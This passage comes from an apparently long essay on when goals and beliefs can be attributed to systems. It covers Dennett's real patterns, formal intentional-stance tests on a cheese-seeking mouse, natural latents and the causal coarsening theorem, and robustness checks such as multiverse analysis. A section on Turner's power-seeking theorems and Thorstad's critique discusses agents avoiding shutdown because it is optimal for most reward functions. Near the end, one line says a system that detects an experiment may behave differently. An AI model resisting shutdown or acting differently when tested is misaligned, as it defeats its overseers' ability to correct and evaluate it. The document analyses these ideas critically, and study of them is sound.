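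In 2007, James Ladyman and Don Ross extended the idea from beliefs to the objects of all the sciences and added a requirement. Roughly, a real pattern must also be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases not yet recorded. "It wants the cheese" meets this requirement for a mouse, because it predicts where the mouse will go when the cheese is somewhere new. A list of the mouse's past moves rewritten as desires fails it, because the list covers only moves already recorded.

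### Rival readings of one person

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared different interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the problem seem too easy. Two people may agree on most of a woman's beliefs and desires but predict different actions. One may expect her to order steak and the other lobster, and no formula converts one set of predictions into the other.

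Each interpreter treats the failures as noise. Dennett holds that if neither ever finds a pattern in the cases where the other predicts better, no deeper fact determines which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. But he thinks an interpretation is wrong if it needs an ever stranger story to explain away its failures.

To illustrate such a stalemate, suppose each interpretation is right about nine in ten of Ella's yes-or-no choices, and their mistakes never coincide. They then agree on 80 percent of the choices and are always right about those. On the other 20 percent, each is right half the time. Someone who uses one interpretation has 0.47 bits of uncertainty per choice, but someone who uses both has only 0.20, because disagreement between the two identifies the choices that are hard to predict. Each interpretation therefore contains information about Ella that the other lacks. This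 supports Dennett's claim that both patterns are real, but it also means that choosing only one discards some of this information.

Dennett distinguishes all this from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. Some people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has by betting on them.

### Rocks and walls that run programs

Similar arguments arose about computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, runs every simple program. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B. A rock never returns to exactly the same physical condition, so it is in a different condition at each of four successive moments. If an observer labels the first and third conditions "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was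 running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the motion of its molecules must have the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. If the program has a reset button that always leads to state A, the rock must have something that counts as the button, and pressing it at any moment must put the rock in a condition labeled "A". Putnam's labels cover only the four conditions that actually occurred, so they don't ensure this. Chalmers also found that such counterfactuals are not quite enough, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial can satisfy them for any program that takes no input. He therefore required a program's states to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

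This reply excludes most rocks and walls, but some freedom of interpretation remains. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly on what a device will do but interpret it as two different computers. The device sometimes makes errors on both interpretations, but the two people disagree about which events are errors. Dennett thinks there is no fact about which computer it really is. According to a summary on the website Geometry Matters, Tyler Millhouse holds that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires. Putnam's labeling would do badly by this standard because it needs a new entry for every moment.

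### Goals that survive every counterfactual

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that Chalmers's restriction still allows goals tailored to a system's behavior. In the paper, a theorist knows the system's whole policy, including its responses to inputs that never arrive. A reading of the system consists of an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and a success event that it supposedly wants to happen at least once. The theorist may attribute the reading if no other policy would make success more likely.

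The proof uses the tailored belief that any departure from a deterministic policy rules out later success. While the system follows the policy, it has a 3/4 chance of success at each step, so the actual policy is certain to succeed eventually. A system that is sure to depart at the first step gets only one chance and fails with probability 1/4. One that departs at the tenth step fails only about once in a million times, but that is still worse than the actual policy, which never fails. The actual policy is therefore the only optimal one.

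Chalmers's restriction works because the program is fixed before anyone examines the rock. An observer chooses the tailored goal after examining the system and makes it fit every counterfactual. Requiring the attributed beliefs to match the real environment could exclude this goal, since a real board does not withhold all future cheese after one unusual step. Kenton and colleagues in effect do this when they test how a system responds to changes in its real environment. Goals about the system's own actions would still need a separate rule.

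A policy that sometimes chooses randomly can't be the only optimal one, because it is an average of deterministic policies and at least one of those must do as well. It can still be interpreted as optimal in trivial ways, such as by assuming the system believes that success is impossible whatever it does. Being uniquely optimal for some goal therefore shows only that a system is deterministic.

This result changes if the theorist compares the system only with others that have the same limitations. In a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver must pass the first motorway exit and take the second, but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. A driver who continues with probability p at every exit succeeds with probability p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Tossing a coin is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. The same coin-tosser performs poorly compared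 with drivers who have a memory, since they could always succeed.

### Reading beliefs off a machine's states

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts from a machine with known rules for how each input changes its internal state. An observer proposes a model of a hidden world and an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state a belief about that world. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change by Bayes' rule whenever the machine changes state.

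One of their machines stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is being tossed. Suppose the first coin lands heads with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, and both are equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds on the second coin and each tail halves them, so a stored value of 3 stands for odds of 8 to 1. If the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4 instead, the same value stands for odds of 27 to 1, and both interpretations are consistent.

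The interpretation fails with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2. A head followed by a tail should multiply the odds on the second coin by 4/3, but the stored value ends up where it started, and one state can't stand for two different beliefs. For two different coins that both remain possible, the interpretation is consistent exactly when their probabilities of heads add up to 1. The observer may choose any pair that meets this condition, but the condition itself comes from the machine's rules.

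*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* uses a related map without probabilities and notes that the choice of map is up to the observer. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether a wider context, such as a designer's intent or natural selection, could favor one interpretation.

### One small machine through the full test

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a hidden state, actions that may change it, observations that give partial information about it, and rewards. The machine passes the test for a given POMDP if it meets two conditions:

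- Whenever the machine can go from state m to state m′ on some input, the belief assigned to m′ is what Bayes' rule gives, starting from the belief assigned to m.
- In every state, the machine's output is an optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo test whether the machine's workings are consistent with a reading. Their test does not compare how well the reading and a rival predict, and unlike the agent-device test, it returns no probability or score. To show that the definition applies to something, they build a machine from a published solution to a POMDP. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. From state 0, for example, the first input takes the machine to 0.25, as Bayes' rule requires.

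A mouse with two internal states, L and R, is easier to check by hand. At each step it smells cheese on the left or the right, enters the matching state and goes that way. Suppose an observer interprets the mouse as believing that cheese appears on a random side at every step and that its sense of smell is correct with probability q. State L then represents a probability of q that the cheese is on the left, whatever the mouse smelled before, so the first condition holds for any q.

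Let r be the reward for reaching the cheese, with a reward of 0 for missing it. Following the smell earns r × q on average and going the other way earns r × (1 − q), so the mouse meets the second condition when

r × (2q − 1) ≥ 0.

| Attributed belief about the cheese | Attributed belief about the nose | Attributed goal | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New side at every step | Right 8 times in 10 | Reach the cheese | Yes |
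| New side at every step | Right 9 times in 10 | Reach the cheese | Yes |
| New side at every step | Right 2 times in 10 | Avoid the cheese | Yes |
| New side at every step | Right 8 times in 10 | Avoid the cheese | No |
| Same side throughout | Right 8 times in 10 | Reach the cheese | No |

The third reading fits, though it may seem perverse, because a mouse that wants to avoid cheese and thinks its nose usually misleads it would behave in exactly this way. The last reading fails because a second smell from the left should make the mouse more confident, for example raising its confidence from 0.80 to 0.94, but its state remains L. Only complete certainty would stay unchanged, and a mouse that was certain from the start that the cheese was on the left would never go right.

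The test has a loophole if the observer interprets the mouse as believing that the cheese never moves and that its own sense of smell is never wrong. State L then means the mouse is certain the cheese is on the left, so a smell from the right is impossible under this reading. The definition doesn't restrict what happens after an impossible input, so the mouse can switch to R and the reading still passes the test. Biehl and Virgo accept such cases because the test depends only on the machine, not its environment, and a system can reason consistently from false beliefs. An observer who wants to exclude this reading must also require it to give some probability to every input the mouse actually receives.

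Two observers who know the machine's rules will get the same answer when they check any line of the table. Abel and colleagues are right that the mouse alone does not determine which reading to use, but which readings fit the mouse and which don't is still a fact about the mouse.

### Noise, and choosing within the set

The test permits only trivial readings of the ordinary mouse that goes toward the cheese four times in five. A machine's output depends only on its state, so the mouse's errors must come from entering the wrong state, which means each smell can lead to either L or R. After a smell from the left, both states must represent the belief that Bayes' rule gives, so they must represent the same belief. Since the mouse goes left in one state and right in the other, both moves must be equally good under that belief. In every permitted reading, therefore, the mouse learns nothing from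 the smell and has no reason to prefer either direction. MEG, however, gives this mouse 0.19 nats for seeking the cheese.

Virgo and colleagues show that, in general, a machine with finitely many states has non-trivial interpretations only if some of its transitions have zero probability. Dennett's patterns, by contrast, can survive a good deal of noise. An exact test therefore suits digital controllers, whose rules an engineer can look up, but would have to be relaxed for animals. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they leave out approximate forms of Bayesian reasoning.

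Even when a system acts exactly optimally, we can't always separate its beliefs from its goals. McGregor and colleagues describe a system that either succeeds at the first step, with probability 0.9, and enters situation X, or fails and enters situation Y. It can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. A system that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. One permitted reading is that the system thinks X is nine times as likely as Y but doesn't care what happens in X. Another is that it is certain it is in Y. Both readings explain the choice of B, though they attribute very different beliefs to the system.

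McGregor and colleagues say that their framework offers no way to identify the better or more natural readings, so it lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. Description length can provide part of what is missing. The tailored reading has to include a complete description of the policy, so it can never be shorter than that description. The reading "it wants the cheese and trusts its nose" can be shorter if the mouse has to find its way through many different mazes.

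The saving in description length counts against tailored goals only when it is measured against a lookup table or some other long account of the mechanism. It doesn't rule out the short tailored readings that Armstrong and Mindermann build from the sensible reading. But a theorist has to find the pattern of cheese-seeking in the mouse's behavior before writing those tailored readings.

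## Which results survive a change of assumptions, and how to test for it

Two observers who interpret the same mouse differently may still agree on some results. In the strongest kind of agreement, a measure returns the same value under both sets of choices, as MEG does when someone rescales the utilities. In a weaker kind, the values change but the systems keep the same ranking. A result may also hold for most of the choices a modeler could make. Mathematicians have proved results of each kind, but every proof holds some other choice fixed.

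### Variables that observers can translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer's concepts must be expressible in terms of another's. Their two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the dependence between the parts with a latent variable, which is a variable that neither of them observes directly. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

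- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

If Λ meets both conditions and Bob's variable satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Λ. This is because it has to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes the value of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation from both only if each determines Λ, which is the redundancy condition. When Alice and Bob both use natural latents, their variables are the same except for their labels.

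Suppose, for example, that a coin has either an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads, that both biases are equally likely, and that X₁ and X₂ are two batches of flips. The batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because an unlucky batch can make the wrong bias look more likely. The table gives the uncertainty about the bias that remains after one batch, and the theorem's upper limit on the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Bob's variable.

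| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty after one batch (bits) | Upper limit given Bob's variable (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0.0017 | 0.0034 |

The same figures apply to a mouse that goes toward the cheese either four times in five or one time in five. With two batches of 25 runs, any observer whose latent variable explains why the batches resemble each other can tell almost for certain which kind it is. But the natural latent here is how often the mouse goes toward the cheese, rather than its goal. A competent cheese-seeker and an incompetent cheese-avoider can go toward the cheese equally often, so the theorem doesn't require Alice and Bob to agree on what the mouse wants.

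In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, a coin can have any bias from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, and most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. The winning side is therefore close to redundant, but it does not satisfy mediation, because batches with 900 and 510 heads lead to different predictions about the next batch even though heads won both. The exact bias satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because no finite batch determines it exactly. The modeler therefore has to decide how finely to record the bias.

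Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions about the two parts and divide the world into those parts in the same way. Each also needs a variable that explains all the dependence between the parts. Observers with different simplicity priors usually make different predictions from a short record, because the invariance theorem limits their disagreement but doesn't remove it.

A natural latent may also not exist. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ matches it four times in five. All four combinations can occur, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either variable alone, and a constant explains none of the 0.28 bits of dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents where many measurements give the same quantity. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the temperature can be measured from any sizable region, and widely separated regions are nearly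 independent once the temperature is known.

### Scores that change while the ranking stays

MEG provides a simple theorem about rankings. Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese with probability p, and the baseline gives that move a probability of q. As p increases, the mouse's score changes at the rate

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)),

which is positive whenever p is greater than q. Among mice that do better than the baseline, the more successful mouse therefore always scores higher.

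For mice that succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a baseline of 1/4 gives scores of 0.67 and 0.27 nats, and a baseline of 1/2 gives 0.19 and 0.02. The scores change a lot, but the more successful mouse scores higher at every baseline below 0.6. In the earlier example, the coarse log reversed the ranking of two mice because its baseline of 1/2 was higher than both their success rates.

Leike and Hutter's result means that, for any two policies that differ, some choice of weights on environments reverses their ranking by Legg-Hutter intelligence. A ranking can therefore survive only within a restricted set of weights, and the modeler has to defend the restriction.

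### The causal coarsening theorem

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) compares two ways to group the detailed states of a cause. The observational partition groups two states together if the effect has the same probabilities after an observer sees either one. The causal partition groups them together if those probabilities are the same after an experimenter produces either one. The two partitions can differ when a hidden factor influences both cause and effect.

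Suppose a mouse is hungry half the time. It goes toward the cheese with probability 0.9 when hungry and 0.5 when fed. A lamp above the board has no effect on the mouse, but the keeper switches it on 80 percent of the time when the mouse is hungry and 20 percent of the time when it is fed. An observer finds that the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.82 when the lamp is on and 0.58 when it is off, so the observational partition separates the two lamp states. An experimenter who sets the lamp at random finds a probability of 0.70 either way, so the causal partition merges them.

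By the theorem, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one for almost all probability distributions. The observational partition may separate states that have the same effects, but it almost never merges states whose effects differ. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have no volume in the space of distributions, just as a line has no area, so any prior that spreads its weight smoothly over this space gives them probability zero.

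This can save many experiments. If a million photographs of the board fall into ten observational groups, an experimenter can test one photograph from each group and then merge the groups that have the same effect. Chalupka and colleagues also tested an algorithm that finds the causal partition from experimental data. They simulated 100 neurons, half of which responded to horizontal and vertical bars in an image. The other neurons fell into a rhythm half the time, whatever the image showed. The algorithm grouped the recordings by their causes and recovered the four kinds of response in the simulation, whereas grouping them by appearance would have split them by this rhythm.

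The exceptions to the theorem matter for agency even though they have zero volume. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside on half the days and 10 on the others, and a perfect thermostat makes the heater add 20 degrees on cold days and 10 on mild ones. The room is always at 20 degrees, so an observer puts both heater settings in the same group. An experimenter who fixes the heater at the high setting finds the room at 20 or 30 degrees, and one who fixes it at the low setting finds it at 10 or 20. The causal partition therefore separates two settings that the observer groups together, which the theorem rules out for almost all distributions.

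An exception occurs only if the hidden factor exactly cancels the effect of the cause. Exact cancellation is very unlikely in most systems, but it is what a regulator is meant to achieve. A real thermostat is imperfect, so the theorem applies to it, but the better it works, the more data an observer needs to detect that the heater settings differ.

Chalupka and colleagues start from detailed variables that someone has already chosen, and assume these variables do not merge states with different effects. If a camera can't distinguish cheddar from brie, no grouping of its images will separate the two cheeses. Chalupka and colleagues leave open what happens when this assumption fails.

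### Results that hold for most permutations of a goal

The best-known results of the "most choices" kind concern power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals, and study which actions are optimal for most goals. They use a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions and probabilities of moving between states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and permuting it reassigns the same numbers among the states.

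In a small case, going left leads to outcome a, while going right lets the system choose between b and c. If the three outcomes have different values, six orderings are possible.

| Outcomes from best to worst | Best move |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | Left |
| a, c, b | Left |
| b, a, c | Right |
| b, c, a | Right |
| c, a, b | Right |
| c, b, a | Right |

If going left leads to outcome a and going right allows a choice between b and c, right is best in four of the six possible orderings of the outcomes by value. In any ordering that ranks a highest, swapping the values of a and b gives an ordering that favors right, and swapping those of a and c gives another. No two of these swaps produce the same ordering, so at least twice as many orderings favor right as favor left. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use the same argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* for the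 video game Pac-Man, where one move leads to immediate death and another to a cherry or an apple.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for probability distributions over reward functions. If the options after one action include a relabeled copy of the options after another, and the two sets of options are suitably separate, then at least as many permutations of any distribution favor the action with more options as favor the other. The observer doesn't have to know the distribution. Turner and Tadepalli show that the system doesn't have to be optimal either, as long as changing its reward function can redirect its behavior. This can include a system that learns by trial and error, but not one that always picks *a*.

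Now suppose the modeler splits outcome a into three outcomes, a₁, a₂ and a₃, which differ in some detail such as the position of the mouse's tail. Three of the five outcomes are now on the left, so left is best in 72 of the 120 orderings of their values. The theorem still holds for any prior over rewards, but it now favors left, because the action it favors depends on how the modeler lists the outcomes.

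Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective* responds to this objection by arguing that the way engineers encode a program's observations and actions determines what counts as a state. The claim that Pac-Man's single game-over screen is an enormous number of states is therefore testable, and it is false for an ordinary version of the game. This is a good answer for a program whose encoding is known, but nobody has specified the encoding for a mouse. A goal may also ignore distinctions that the encoding makes. For example, if a₁, a₂ and a₃ always have the same value, right is again best in four of six orderings.

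In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a case in which the extra states are real. Turner and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions because shutdown offers no further options. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favors entering it. If defenders of the argument accept this, then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see all the dream states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

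Thorstad also points out that an agent pursues its own values, not permutations of them. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, however many permutations of its values favor staying on. The count of four in six gives a probability of two thirds only if an observer considers all six orderings equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

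Combining results that each hold for most choices is also risky, because they may not hold together for most choices. Outcome b is not the worst in four of the six orderings, and neither is c, but both statements are true only in the two orderings where a is the worst. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem. It shows that one state has less power than a second, and the second less than a third, each for most distributions, but it doesn't show that both inequalities hold together for most distributions.

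### Finding where the verdict changes

Few measures of agency have theorems like these, so a modeler usually has to change the inputs and recompute the result. The record of five runs, four toward the cheese and one away, is small enough to illustrate several methods.

A tipping-point analysis finds how far one input must move before the conclusion changes. The record is 2.6 times as likely if the subject is a cheese-seeker that is right four times in five than if it chooses by coin toss, so prior odds of 2.6 to 1 against cheese-seeking would lower the final probability to one half. For the triangle's direct path to the magenta balloon, the tipping point was about 3,800 equally weighted goals. The modeler doesn't have to defend a particular prior, because readers can judge whether the conclusion holds by comparing the tipping point with their own beliefs.

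Varying one input at a time can miss changes that reverse the verdict only in combination. Suppose the goal-free alternative is a mouse that always turns toward the brighter side of the board, which happens to be where the cheese is two times in three. The log doesn't record the light. The seeker then predicts the record 1.24 times as well as the alternative, so it stays ahead if the prior odds are even. It also stays ahead if the alternative is the original coin toss and the prior odds are 2 to 1 against the seeker. With both changes together, the final odds are 0.62 to 1 and the verdict reverses. A distant tipping point for one input therefore shows only that a modest change in that input alone would not reverse the verdict.

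### Bounds over a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces a single prior with a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities. If reasonable observers give cheese-seeking a prior probability between 0.2 and 0.8, with a coin toss as the alternative, their posteriors after the five runs range from 0.40 to 0.91, so they could still disagree about whether the mouse is seeking cheese. If the mouse kept up the same success rate for 25 runs, the range would be 0.97 to 0.998, and they would all conclude that it very probably is.

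The same method works for a prior over goals. In the test with four balloons, with equal prior weight on each balloon, the agent mixture led by 6.85 nats on the direct path to the magenta balloon. Suppose observers agree on 90 percent of that prior but can distribute the remaining 10 percent among the balloons in any way. The lead then stays between about 6.7 and 7.1 nats, because the agent mixture's probability for the path is between 0.9 and 1.3 times its original value.

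These bounds guarantee that no prior in the set reverses the verdict, including priors nobody thought to try. But the bounds depend on which priors the researcher includes. If the 10 percent could go to any goal, including one tailored to the path, the upper limit would rise to about 16 nats. If the prior probability of cheese-seeking could be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior could be too, whatever the mouse did. Narrow bounds may therefore reflect strong evidence or just a narrow set of priors. The bounds also don't protect against a mistaken behavior model or a missing variable, because only the prior varies within the set.

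### Running every defensible combination

In 2016 Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of data-processing choices and report all the results. A modeler can do the same with the inputs to an agency measure. The table gives the probability of cheese-seeking after the five runs for three behavior models, two baselines and two priors. "Unknown" means every success rate from 0 to 1 has equal weight, as in the test by Orseau and colleagues.

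| Seeker's success rate | Mouse with no goal | Result with prior 1/2 | Result with prior 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Tosses a coin | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | Turns toward the light | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | Tosses a coin | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | Turns toward the light | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Unknown | Tosses a coin | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Unknown | Turns toward the light | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Only five of the twelve combinations give a probability above one half, so reporting just the 0.72 in the top row would mislead readers. The table also shows that the conclusion depends on all three inputs, which would not have been clear from finding a tipping point for each input separately.

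But the share of combinations is not a probability, because it depends on which behavior models the modeler includes. Suppose the modeler adds two more, with success rates of 0.75 and 0.85, and each favors cheese-seeking in three of its four combinations. The share favoring cheese-seeking then rises from 5 out of 12 to 11 out of 20, a majority, even though the mouse's behavior hasn't changed. Splitting outcome a into three outcomes changed the permutation count in the same way.

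More data help only up to a point. If the mouse goes toward the cheese in 40 of 50 runs, nine of the twelve combinations favor cheese-seeking. Two of the other three assume a success rate of 0.95 and a mouse that turns toward the light. At that rate, a seeker would make two or three errors in 50 runs, but this mouse made ten. This is good evidence against that behavior model, but simply counting combinations gives the ones that use it as much weight as the others.

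The people who run a multiverse analysis usually decide which choices are defensible, so they can influence the result by leaving out awkward options or listing convenient ones several times. Two safeguards are to publish the list of choices before computing any results and to let a critic add to it. If every combination gives the same verdict, the verdict doesn't depend on which of the listed choices were made, but it could still depend on choices that nobody listed.

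### Known non-agents as controls

A modeler can also run the measure on systems that everyone agrees are not agents. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, does this for empowerment, which measures how much a system's choice of actions can influence what happens outside it. Empowerment is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from action sequences to outcomes. A system with only one available action scores 0 bits, however active it appears.

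A second control is a system driven by an outside schedule. It scores 1 bit if the modeler treats the schedule as the system's own choice, because two schedules lead to two distinguishable outcomes, and 0 if the modeler correctly treats the schedule as part of the environment. This control tests the model as well as the formula, since the false positive comes from drawing the boundary between system and environment in the wrong place.

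If a non-agent used as a control scores as an agent, the measure or the model has a flaw, but a correct score is weaker evidence that they are sound. A measure that correctly classifies 20 randomly chosen non-agents could still have a false positive rate as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, and this limit applies only to systems like the ones tested. Reporting the margin also helps. In the test by Orseau and colleagues, the random walk was classified as a device by only 2.5 nats.

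Controls must be systems that people agree are not agents, so they come from the clear cases. A measure that classifies these correctly may still be unreliable on disputed cases such as thermostats. Testing on controls also cannot show whether the measure misses actual agents.

### Prediction under interventions

Varying the inputs shows how much a verdict depends on them, but not which inputs are right. An experiment can sometimes show that. In the original runs, the cheese was usually on the brighter side, so cheese-seeking and turning toward the light predicted similar behavior. If an experimenter always puts the cheese on the darker side, a mouse that always turns toward the light will never reach it, while a mouse that seeks cheese should still reach it four times in five. A single run toward the cheese then rules out the hypothesis that the mouse always turns toward the light, whatever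 an observer's prior odds.

The modeler has to fix the hypotheses before the experiment, because a goal adjusted afterwards can fit any outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues ran this kind of test by changing the preferences of their simulated voters.

Someone still has to decide which interventions count as a fair test. A supporter of the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking the cheese might only move the cheese, while a critic might also change the light, the smell or the mouse's last meal. The hypothesis is more convincing if it passes tests the critic chose. Some interventions are impossible or unethical, and a system that detects the experiment may behave differently during it.

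An experiment can separate two hypotheses only if they make different predictions, so rearranging the board cannot distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's competent cheese-seeker from their perfectly incompetent cheese-avoider.
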